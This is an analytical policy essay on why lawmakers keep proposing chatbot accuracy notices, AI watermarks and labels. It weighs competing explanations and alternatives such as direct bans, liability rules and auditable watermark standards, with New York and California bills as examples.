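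Under UK law, a filter is only one possible part of a platform's response to illegal content. Platforms must assess the risk of such content, take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the law doesn't cover a chatbot that only talks to its own user, doesn't search several websites or databases and can't produce pornography. Such a chatbot could still give someone dangerous answers about suicide.

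Ofcom welcomed X's restrictions but continued its investigation, opened on 12 January, to find out what had gone wrong. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet decided whether X had broken them.

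## Why the same proposals keep returning

Assembly Member Clyde Vanel hopes to negotiate over an accuracy notice again in 2027, three years after introducing the first bill. Lawmakers in Congress and 18 states proposed marking or labelling AI content within about three years of one another, and the European Union, China, India and South Korea all have rules on it. There are several rival explanations for this repetition, and they have different practical implications. Better briefings might change what lawmakers propose if they misunderstand watermarks, but probably won't if they choose watermarks to avoid an argument about truth.

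### Ordinary reasons for a proposal to return

Some of the repetition comes from the legislative calendar. Most of the failed bills that Fábrega and colleagues collected died because a legislative session ended, and a sponsor can introduce such a bill again in the next one. New York's notice bill came back this way in 2025. The Assembly had run out of time, not voted it down, so its return doesn't show that legislators ignored a failure. The calendar explains why one legislature sees the same bill twice, but not why so many legislatures thought of marking in the first place.

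An old idea may also deserve another try because the technology has improved, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason proposals return. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier for low accuracy and now has a watermark that works tolerably on longer passages, and Anthropic's newer filters refuse far fewer harmless requests. If such improvements were the main reason, proposals would cluster where the tools had got better, and drafters would discuss how well the tools work. California's decision to cover images, video and audio but not text fits this pattern, but most of the 43 documents in the collection don't. The only technical property Fábrega and colleagues found in any of them was robustness, meaning how well a mark survives changes, and only ten documents mentioned it. None set a limit on false positives. Better technology also can't explain the return of notices, since the technology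 for showing a sentence on a screen hasn't changed since 2023.

The pattern could also be partly an illusion, because successful fixes leave political debate. Few people campaign for spam filters now that every email company has one. The fixes still under debate are therefore mostly failures and partial successes. A fair test would start from a list of proposals compiled before anyone knew how they turned out. The 43 documents come fairly close, because Fábrega and colleagues chose them by keyword and date, regardless of what became of them. But the keywords included "watermark" and "disclosure", so the collection can't show how often lawmakers preferred some other remedy.

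*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, looked more broadly at AI bills in Congress and found that every bill it reviewed required some form of disclosure. This is better evidence that lawmakers habitually propose disclosure, although many of the requirements concern how companies collect people's data, and a bill that requires disclosure can also contain many other measures.

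### Remedies that are ready when an incident happens

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's influential 1984 account of how ideas become policy. Public attention jumps from one problem to another, often after a dramatic event. Specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups develop solutions much more slowly, and often before anyone has asked for them. Politicians' willingness to act changes separately, with elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when a problem, a solution and willing politicians coincide, which Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Most windows close before anyone uses them, so advocates keep a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

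Kingdon built on a 1972 model of organisations by Cohen, March and Olsen. They described organisations as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026).

Specialists and politicians discard most ideas. Those that survive tend to look technically feasible, fit the specialists' values, cost a tolerable amount, seem acceptable to the public and have a chance of winning elected politicians' support. Only technical feasibility has much to do with whether an idea works, and a notice meets the other four criteria very well.

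If Kingdon is right, the remedy should exist before the incident, be proposed soon after it and fit it only loosely. New York's notice bill meets all three conditions. Vanel introduced it within weeks of the chatbot's false accusations, and it required a warning much like the one Meta already displayed. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) gives another example of a rule that followed high-profile incidents, California's law requiring bots to identify themselves. Provenance records were also ready early. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded the C2PA coalition in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made AI-generated content a pressing subject for legislators. Political scientists call such a group an instrument constituency because a particular tool unites its members, who may look for problems it could solve.

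Opinion polls suggest that the public readily accepts labels. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 76 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. OpenAI's 2023 survey found similar enthusiasm for a detection tool, and an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found it for labels. These results mostly measure a wish to know what AI made, not support for a particular law. Enthusiasm may also fall when people consider the drawbacks, since most of the ChatGPT users in OpenAI's survey expected false accusations.

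Some incidents lead to new laws rather than technical fixes such as labels. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes the response after AI-made nude images of students circulated at Westfield High School in New Jersey in October 2023. Victims and their families campaigned for action, and in April 2025 the state made deceptive deepfakes a crime. The federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, followed in May.

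Kingdon's defenders can reply that criminal law was also a ready-made remedy. That may be true, but a theory that fits both outcomes can't predict which remedy legislators will choose. Cairney and Zahariadis call Kingdon's account a flexible metaphor and ask whether researchers can pin down its causal claims. Researchers applied the account at least 311 times between 2000 and 2014, in at least 65 countries, but few of those studies stayed close to the original concepts. Hemesath (2025) adds in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that governments sometimes act when nobody has a worked-out solution to offer. So Kingdon's account helps explain when proposals return, but is much less help in explaining why the proposal is so often a label.

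### Avoiding arguments about harm and truth

Susser and colleagues suggest that these proposals keep returning partly because "Was this made by AI?" looks like a narrow technical question that somebody could answer. Asking it lets lawmakers put off harder questions about which content is harmful, which institutions deserve trust and who should decide. A watermark rule also shows voters that lawmakers have responded, at very little cost.

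If this is right, we would expect legislators to choose labels when they disagree about harm and bans when they agree, and much of the record fits. Hardly anyone defends fake nude images of schoolchildren, and the Westfield case led to criminal legislation. American politicians disagree bitterly about which political claims are false, and the marking bills address elections more often than any other specific subject.

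Legislators do sometimes rely on judgement, though. Five of the bills covered only AI changes that alter the meaning of the content, and another ten covered only fakes that appear real. Some of these depend on what "a reasonable person" would think, which courts will have to decide later.

New York's notice bill is harder for Susser and colleagues to explain. Nobody was arguing that a chatbot should be free to invent harassment allegations against legislators, so the sponsors had no obvious conflict to avoid, yet they still chose a notice. The best reply is that a general duty to be accurate would also have applied to disputed claims.

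Avoiding such questions can also be wise. A legislator may prefer a label on the principle that officials should not rule on political truth, but the bill would look the same if the legislator only wanted to avoid a fight.

### What companies gain and what they resist

Companies may prefer these remedies because they leave products almost unchanged. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees on AI, gives some support to this view. Industry had disproportionate influence on the committees' work, and the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI. They also treated harms as individual and reduced the problem of biased algorithms to a requirement for risk assessments, without settling how to define bias.

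The simple form of the explanation fails because companies have fought even the lightest requirements. Trade groups asked Governor Hochul to veto the accuracy notice, which would have required a chatbot company to add one line to a screen. The main association of advertising agencies objected to New York's label for synthetic performers. OpenAI held back its text watermark for years, and Fábrega and colleagues expect providers in general to see such marks as bad for business.

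The think tank ITIF opposes mandatory labels for AI-generated content but still recommends voluntary ones. ITIF's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) argues that marks are too easy to tamper with and wouldn't solve the problems policymakers care about, such as disinformation and deepfakes. ITIF recommends specific measures against each of those harms, along with media literacy campaigns and voluntary C2PA labels for all online content.

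More plausibly, companies resist nearly every mandate but fight hardest against the expensive ones, so the weak ones get through. Susser and colleagues similarly predict that AI companies will oppose rules that make them label individual items but will spend less effort fighting a duty to publish overall statistics.

The best evidence for this version is New York's S 5668. The bill's chatbot reminders and suicide procedure became law through the state budget, but its duty of accuracy did not. Pressure from companies could explain that result, but so could legislators' own doubts about making businesses liable for every misleading answer. Determining which mattered more would require lobbying records.

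### Free-speech law in the United States

American courts rarely allow a government to ban speech because of its content, but they are more lenient when it makes businesses disclose facts. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court accepted a requirement to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. Such a requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and must not be unduly burdensome. A ban on deepfakes is therefore more likely to fail in court than a labeling requirement, which gives people drafting a law a reason to choose labels.

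A ruling from October 2024 illustrates this pressure. A federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, leaving in force only a requirement to disclose manipulation in audio recordings. But the judge also objected to the law's label for parody videos, which had to be so large that it could fill the screen. Other courts have upheld disclosure requirements more readily. One approved New York's rule that sellers must disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set prices.

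Mandatory labels carry legal risk, however. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices, partly because one of the notices mentioned abortion, a controversial subject. The governors of New York and Louisiana both cited free speech when they vetoed disclosure bills.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that the EU, China, India and South Korea all require marks or labels, and none of them is subject to the First Amendment. After adopting labels for deepfakes, the EU also banned systems that make intimate images without consent, so its labels were not simply a substitute for bans that courts would strike down. American law may well steer American legislators away from banning political deepfakes, but it can't explain why labels are popular elsewhere.

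### Overestimating how well we understand a tool

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they tried to explain. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Researchers have since found the illusion in experts and children too.

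One possible cause is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker. When they ask "How does this work?", they usually want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Similarly, someone who knows that a watermark "shows that AI made something" knows what it does, but may not know about the secret key, the detector, the threshold and the company that has to run them.

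Many drafts look as though their writers made this mistake. Most of those that required a hidden mark never mentioned a way of detecting it. Five bills used the word "watermark" without defining it. One bill in Congress required every AI output to include a disclaimer but did not say where or how to put one in a picture or a recording. Drafters who were in a hurry or meant to leave the details to experts could have written the same text, and ten of the 43 documents did tell government agencies to develop standards. Giving legislators Rozenblit and Keil's test would show whether misunderstanding is common among them, but not whether it caused the gaps in these drafts.

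In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how a policy would work. Participants then said they understood it less well and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their views had no such effect. A committee could try a similar exercise by asking a bill's sponsor to explain step by step how a watermark would reduce fraud.

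The effect on people's positions has not held up. Crawford and Ruscio ran three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and none of the key effects was statistically significant (*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*). The entry on that paper in FORRT's replication database adds a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues, in which people who spelled out their understanding took more extreme positions. The illusion is well established, but making people aware of it doesn't reliably change what they support. The exercise might still improve a bill by exposing missing steps, even if the sponsor remains just as keen on it.

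### Meeting the form of a rule

Weak remedies may also last because nobody measures what they achieve. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying exactly what employers had to do. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Meeting the visible form of a rule without achieving its purpose is called symbolic compliance.

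Nemecek and colleagues argue that watermarking is following the same pattern. A company that announces a watermark gets credit for acting responsibly without having to reveal how well the mark works. A stronger system costs more to run and may drive users to a rival. The policy may also change before the investment pays off, as it did when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

Symbolic compliance could explain why the same proposals keep returning. If officials check only that a mark or notice exists, they can count the remedy as a success even if it doesn't prevent failures, and after the next incident people ask for a stronger version. New York City responded similarly when it strengthened the disclaimer on its business chatbot, which kept giving false advice.

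Symbolic compliance explains the August 2026 audit less well, because about half of the companies appeared to have no public detector. A company that wanted to look compliant would at least have put up a web page. This looks more like ordinary non-compliance, which weak enforcement could explain. OpenAI also published detection rates that show how often its watermark fails on short passages, which a company that only wanted to look responsible would have had little reason to do. Symbolic compliance also mainly explains why remedies survive once they are in place, not why someone first proposes them.

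### Rules on human oversight

Many critics attribute the repetition to faith in technology. *The Future for Fixing* (Johnston, 2020) traces that faith to enthusiastic promoters, companies looking for markets and media that repeat their hopes. Fear contributes too, because people facing a looming problem want a reassuring solution. If faith in technology were the main cause, remedies that rely on people should return less often.

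Rules on human oversight allow a rough test, because they respond to a risky algorithm by adding a person. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. The policies can also make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Green warned against seeking such a "regulatory fix" in an op-ed quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021).

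Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with part of the problem by requiring that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why this provision is hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer deferred too much, a regulator usually has to know what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. The causes of the bias also don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers.

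*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests for Article 14 will range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular setting. The experiments would give real evidence but need considerable expertise. If most organisations use checklists, oversight could become merely symbolic.

Lawmakers also return to oversight, which requires no new technology, so faith in technology can't be the whole explanation. Free-speech law isn't needed to explain the pattern either, because most of the algorithms involved make or inform official decisions and publish nothing. Green's survey has the same limitation as the collection of marking bills. It covers only policies that prescribe oversight, so it can't show how often governments considered oversight and chose something stricter.

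### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations can all be true because they apply at different stages. An incident creates an opportunity to change policy, and the remedies already available limit what policymakers can choose. Free-speech law and the wish to avoid conflict then favour some of those remedies over others, companies weaken the text, and the result stays in place for lack of testing.

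It is unclear from the evidence how much each factor contributes, mainly because the factors would lead to such similar laws. Low cost, avoided conflict and industry pressure would all produce rules that are easy to agree on and require little of anyone. The Westfield case doesn't show whether avoided conflict or free-speech law mattered more, because sexual images of minors are widely condemned and also have weak First Amendment protection.

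New York first addressed companion chatbots with reminders, then in October 2026 banned a dozen companion features for children, so a simple remedy does not always prevent a stronger one. Wide agreement about protecting children may explain the ban, as Susser and colleagues' argument would suggest, but legislators may also have learned that reminders were not enough.

An experiment could separate misunderstanding from the political explanations. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators a short account of how a proposed watermark or notice works and what trials have found, then ask the whole group which remedies they would support. If misunderstanding is the main cause, support for the weaker remedies should be lower among those who read the account. If legislators mainly want something cheap that nobody will fight over, reading it should barely change their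 support.

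## What the pattern implies for AI governance

Legislators who expect bills requiring notices or watermarks to keep coming back have to decide whether to oppose, tolerate or improve them. Such weak fixes may do harm by reassuring people and taking the place of stronger rules, or they may be first steps that stronger rules grow out of.

### Do weak fixes displace stronger rules?

The argument that weak fixes do damage has four premises:

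1. The fix prevents little of the harm it targets.
2. People believe it prevents more than it does.
3. That belief lowers their support for stronger rules.
4. Without the weak fix, a stronger rule would have had a real chance of passing.

Most evidence on accuracy notices fits the claim that they prevent little. There is also some evidence of false assurance. People who saw AI labels on some posts accepted more false claims illustrated with genuine photographs. Ben Green found that promises of human oversight make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

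For a long time, the claim about lost support was only a suspicion. It came up in arguments over "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein recall that the economist Richard Thaler, a leading advocate of nudges, complained in 2017 about the lack of evidence. The only source cited for the claim was an opinion piece Loewenstein had co-written. The three researchers then ran six experiments.

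Participants said whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some could also introduce a nudge that signed households up for renewable energy unless they opted out. In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70 per cent backed the tax when it was the only policy available and 55 per cent when they could also choose the nudge. In another, with 802 people, the energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 per cent, while a nudge about retirement savings left it at 44 per cent, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Expertise didn't prevent the effect. Among graduates of a public policy school, 76 per cent supported the tax if they considered it first, compared with 59 per cent if they considered the nudge first.

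The last experiment is the most useful for AI policy. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 per cent, but support for the nudge hardly changed. A legislator who learns how little a notice does might therefore become more willing to vote for something stronger while still supporting the notice.

In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) distinguish policies that help individuals cope with a system from policies that change the system, and argue that attention to the former draws support away from the latter. They also think their own earlier work on nudges may have helped companies that have long promoted individual remedies while lobbying against taxes and regulation. Even if nobody's opinion changes, individual remedies can displace systemic ones by using up limited money, staff and research time.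 A chatbot notice is clearly an individual remedy, since it leaves the system's errors in place and relies on the user to watch for them.

Chater and Loewenstein's evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. In a Japanese study, households randomly assigned to report their energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax. But a meta-analysis of environmental behaviour found only a small negative effect on support for policy. They accept that the two approaches can work together, as warning labels, taxes and smoking bans have done against cigarettes. One critic, who had led work on behavioural policy for over a decade, replied that the field had always aimed to improve existing policies, not replace them.

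The effect may also be smaller for AI than for carbon taxes. Voters pay a carbon tax themselves, and in the last experiment, telling them that the revenue could reduce other taxes raised support to 73 per cent. The direct costs of making AI companies liable would fall mainly on the companies, so voters have less reason to look for a painless substitute. Legislators may have more reason, because they hear from the companies. But trade groups also fought New York's accuracy notice, which suggests they did not expect it to protect them from something worse.

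There seems to be no equivalent experiment on AI rules. New York passed a law requiring reminders for companion chatbots, while a proposed duty of accuracy failed. This is consistent with the reminders displacing the duty, but the duty might have failed anyway.

### Do weak fixes lead to stronger ones?

The first-step argument holds only if three things are true. The weak rule has to make companies or governments build something, such as a detector, a technical standard or an enforcement office. A stronger rule has to be able to use what they build. And legislators have to then pass that stronger rule.

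Companies did build tools around August 2026, when the Californian and European marking rules began to apply. OpenAI's text watermark is the clearest example. The company held one back for years, then made it standard only in the European Union, where the law required it. The European rule carries heavy fines, so this example supports binding rules more than weak ones. Other companies did less, and about half of those that Indicator checked in August appeared to have no public detector.

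A stronger rule could use some of what companies have already built. OpenAI and Google, for instance, now share a watermarking technology for images, and California's platform duties, which start in January 2027, will depend on records that providers have already begun to attach to content. An on-screen notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives regulators almost nothing they could later use to make chatbots more accurate.

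Legislators have sometimes gone beyond reminders and labels. In October 2025 California required companion chatbots to remind children that they were not human. Less than a year later, Levy reports, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit. New York, which had also required reminders, later banned certain companion features for children. The EU added a ban on systems that make intimate images without consent to its earlier rules on labeling deepfakes.

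These sequences count against the idea that a weak rule usually blocks a stronger one. They support the first-step argument less than they appear to, because an audit of risks to children doesn't seem to depend on the reminders that came before it. All three also concern children or sexual images, where legislators broadly agree about the harm. No comparable rule has followed the labels on political deepfakes or the attempts to require accuracy notices.

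### Sarewitz and Nelson's rules applied to AI

Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules give another way to choose among the five proposals. The table turns each rule into a question.

| Proposal | Does the tool contain the solution? | Are the results easy to judge? | Is there a core to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | No. The user has to doubt the answer and check it. | Partly. Display is easy to verify, but better decisions are not. | No. Wording and timing can improve, but there is little technology. |
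| Watermarks | Partly. They identify a source, but someone has to look and act. | Yes for detection; no for reduced deception. | Yes. Researchers can improve the signal and the detector. |
| Labels | No. The effect depends on how viewers interpret them. | No. Belief, sharing and persuasion can give different answers. | Little. Better detection helps with placement, not interpretation. |
| Fact-checking layers | Yes for simple lookups; no where checking needs judgement. | Yes where there is an agreed source; no for disputed claims. | Yes. Search and checking models keep improving. |
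| Output filters | Yes for known images; only partly where harm depends on context. | Yes for matching; less so for dual-use science. | Yes. Newer filters wrongly block far fewer requests. |

Filters and fact-checkers do best, but only on narrow tasks such as matching a known image or looking up a software package. Research money should go to those tasks first. Notices and labels can still be worth having because people have a right to know, but the rules give little reason to expect technical research to turn either into a cure for deception.

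The rules also don't account for opponents who deliberately evade a fix, which matters a great deal for AI. Someone who wants to deceive people can switch to a model that doesn't watermark its output, whereas vaccination and the teaching of reading face no such opponent. Watermarks can therefore look better in the table than they would in a fraud investigation.

### Regulating the harm directly

A law can ban a harmful act and leave companies to work out how to prevent it. *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), by Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends this approach for sexual deepfakes. The paper notes that users of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, could remove its watermark by disabling one line of code. There was also little evidence that watermarks worked well when a model altered an existing photograph, which is how "undressing"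 apps work. The paper still supports watermarks because even a small inconvenience discourages some casual users.

Direct regulation avoids several problems with marking. For example, a ban on intimate deepfakes applies whether or not the image has a watermark or deceives anyone. Klyman and DiResta would also hold companies responsible when their systems make sexual images of children, since they can clean their training data and filter the output.

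Enforcement is the main weakness. The police can usually enforce a criminal law only after the image has spread, and they have to find whoever made it. Rules for companies apply more broadly but can also be slow to enforce, as Ofcom's unfinished investigation into X shows. The EU's ban on intimate-image systems is too new to judge.

Other direct rules burden people who have done nothing wrong. New York's ban on unsafe companion features gives the attorney general serious powers, including asking a court to shut a chatbot down. But a company can apply the ban only if it knows which users are children, so adults may have to pass age checks too. According to LaCasse, providers must offer several ways of checking age, at least one of which doesn't rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

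This approach is also much harder to extend to political falsehoods, because legislators can't define them as precisely as non-consensual sexual images and American courts might not allow a ban.

### Liability that a notice can't remove

New York's S 7263, which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in April 2025, takes a different approach and would stop companies from using a notice to avoid liability. The first version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have made a business liable if its chatbot gave "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed professional may give. Anyone harmed could have sued for damages, and the business could not have escaped liability merely by telling users that the chatbot wasn't human.

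In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) argued that the law would hold a person responsible for posing as a doctor and giving advice that makes someone ill, and that people should likewise be able to seek damages from a chatbot's operator.

The bill's text went well beyond her example. A chatbot could have broken the rule without pretending to be a doctor. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and professional practice began. The law firm Perkins Coie warned in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* that businesses might restrict or abandon chatbots that give legal and health information, including useful ones. That would be a loss for people who can't afford a lawyer.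 Dechert, another law firm, compares the bill with laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee, which cover a narrower range of professions.

In May 2026 Gonzalez's bill became much narrower. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, an operator would break the law only by knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, and would not be liable if a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards. The amended text removed the right to sue, leaving the attorney general to seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It kept the ban on using a notice to disclaim liability.

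These changes address the complaint about vagueness, but they do not cover most bad advice. Steven Schwartz relied on cases that ChatGPT invented, but nothing in his account suggests that it posed as a lawyer. A patient who followed a dangerous recommendation from a chatbot that said it was an AI would have no claim under the bill either.

Both versions also require a notice that the user is talking to AI, in letters at least as large as the largest other text on the website. The amendment reduced the liability but left the notice unchanged. Someone worried about displacement would expect this, although the critics' objections to the original liability rule were good enough to explain the change on their own.

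LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went back to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026 without a floor vote. In August Gonzalez introduced a nearly identical bill that adds teachers, again called *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

Governments can sometimes try to hold AI companies liable without passing a new AI law. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their existing consumer-protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults. General laws don't have to define AI, but companies must wait for the courts to decide what those laws require.

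### Standards that somebody can test

Nemecek and colleagues would keep watermark mandates but make compliance measurable. They want a shared set of tests, independent laboratories to run them and penalties for companies that fail or refuse. Laboratories would test a system before release, regularly afterwards and again after a serious failure. The US standards agency NIST could certify systems and keep a public register, while a faster-moving group of researchers maintained the tests.

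The draft scorecard awards up to five points on each measure. Full marks for detection require a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent and a miss rate below 1 per cent under a defined set of attacks, and at least two independent laboratories must have verified the results. The scorecard doesn't specify a pass mark, the number a regulator would need most. OpenAI's text watermark falls far short of full marks on short passages even before anyone edits them, so a law that required full marks would effectively ban text that can't be reliably watermarked.

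Nemecek and colleagues concede that their plan could slow development, burden small companies and open-source projects, and conflict with other countries' rules. They suggest limiting the number of queries or running tests in a controlled environment so that auditors' access to detectors doesn't help people evade them. Even a perfect audit would show only that the watermark works, not that platforms display a label or that fewer people are deceived by fakes.

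### Measuring a whole platform

Susser and colleagues propose using watermarks to estimate how much AI-made material a platform or institution contains, much as health officials test wastewater to track a disease in a city without testing each resident.

A watermark that is too unreliable for judging one student can be good enough for this. Take the university that checks 1,000 passages with a detector that finds 80 per cent of marked passages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If it flags 89 passages, the university can't tell which of those flags are mistakes. But it can estimate the marked share, p, from the share flagged, f:

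p = (f − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01)

If f is 0.089, then p is 0.10, so about 10 per cent of the passages carry the mark. Random variation would usually shift that estimate by at most about two percentage points. The university could then change how it sets assignments without accusing anyone.

The estimate is accurate only if the assumed detection rate is. If students reword their work and the true rate is 40 per cent, the same 89 flags mean that about 20 per cent of the passages came from the marked model. Susser and colleagues expect less evasion when nobody faces punishment, which would keep the true rate closer to the assumed one. The detector would still miss text from unmarked models.

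They suggest that a music service could publish the share of AI-made songs in each genre or in each pool of money it divides among artists, and that the preprint site arXiv could measure how scientific writing is changing. ArXiv has already stopped accepting some kinds of computer science paper because of a surge in AI-written submissions, but it based that decision on rough judgement. It also began banning authors whose papers contained invented references, which caused a controversy that using overall statistics might have avoided.

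Outside researchers need the platform's cooperation to get the representative sample these figures require. A platform that profits from cheap AI-made songs may prefer not to have them. Forged watermarks could also distort the totals, and watermarks that identify individual accounts could be used for surveillance. Susser and colleagues add that policymakers might treat monitoring as a quick fix and never decide what to do about the results.

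### Rewriting a watermark mandate

Fábrega and colleagues recommend that policymakers first explain how marking would reduce a particular harm, then fit the requirements to that setting. They also ask for more attention to privacy and to who will run the detectors, and warn against making it a crime to remove a mark. They want policymakers to help choose between competing technical properties instead of leaving the choice to engineers. For instance, most watermarks can be forged, so a law that treated one as proof that a company had made an offensive image could punish the wrong company.

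These recommendations are deliberately general, and they leave legislators with the hard work of choosing numbers. Consider an invented mandate that borrows its last seven words from an Illinois bill: "Providers shall watermark all AI-generated content in a way that is permanent or unable to be easily removed." A more precise version might read:

> To help large platforms label images from widely used generators, a provider with more than one million monthly users shall watermark the images its system makes. Its detector shall recognise at least 95 per cent of them after the compression, cropping and rotation listed in the schedule, and shall wrongly flag no more than 0.1 per cent of images made without AI. Two independent laboratories shall test both rates before release and every year afterwards. This law expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

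The bill loses some supporters when it states its purpose, because people who wanted it to stop email fraud or student cheating can see that it covers only images. Achieving that purpose also depends on platforms looking for the mark and showing a label, which the bill doesn't require. The legislature would need to add a rule for platforms and would then face opposition from a second industry.

The detection threshold gives companies a target they can test. It applies to a large set of images, so one failure doesn't break the law. A requirement that every output carry a readable mark would be impossible to meet. But companies will design for the alterations listed in the schedule. Someone who alters an image in some other way may remove the mark without putting the company in breach, so officials will have to keep updating the schedule.

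On a large platform, the false-positive limit would still allow many wrong labels. Suppose people upload ten million images a day, of which 1 per cent carry the watermark. The detector would correctly flag 95,000 images and wrongly flag about 9,900, so roughly one label in eleven would be wrong. Cutting the limit to 0.01 per cent would reduce that to about one in a hundred if detection stayed the same, but a stricter threshold usually misses more marked images.

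A lower limit on false positives also requires a larger audit. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, a laboratory has to test about 3,000 images made without AI and find no false flags. For 0.01 per cent, it needs about 30,000. Someone has to collect those images, confirm that no AI was involved and pay for two sets of tests. A new generator can't go on sale until the laboratories have finished. If providers choose and pay the laboratories, the laboratories have a reason to be lenient. If the government pays instead, the bill is no longer almost free for it. Small companies below the user threshold avoid these costs, but their images go unmarked.

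An expiry date in a law requiring labels on AI images forces legislators to review the results, though it also gives companies a reason to delay investment in case the law lapses. For the review to be useful, researchers need to measure, before the law takes effect, how often unlabelled AI images deceive people. That means spending money and perhaps several months on a study just after an incident, when legislators are under the most pressure to act.
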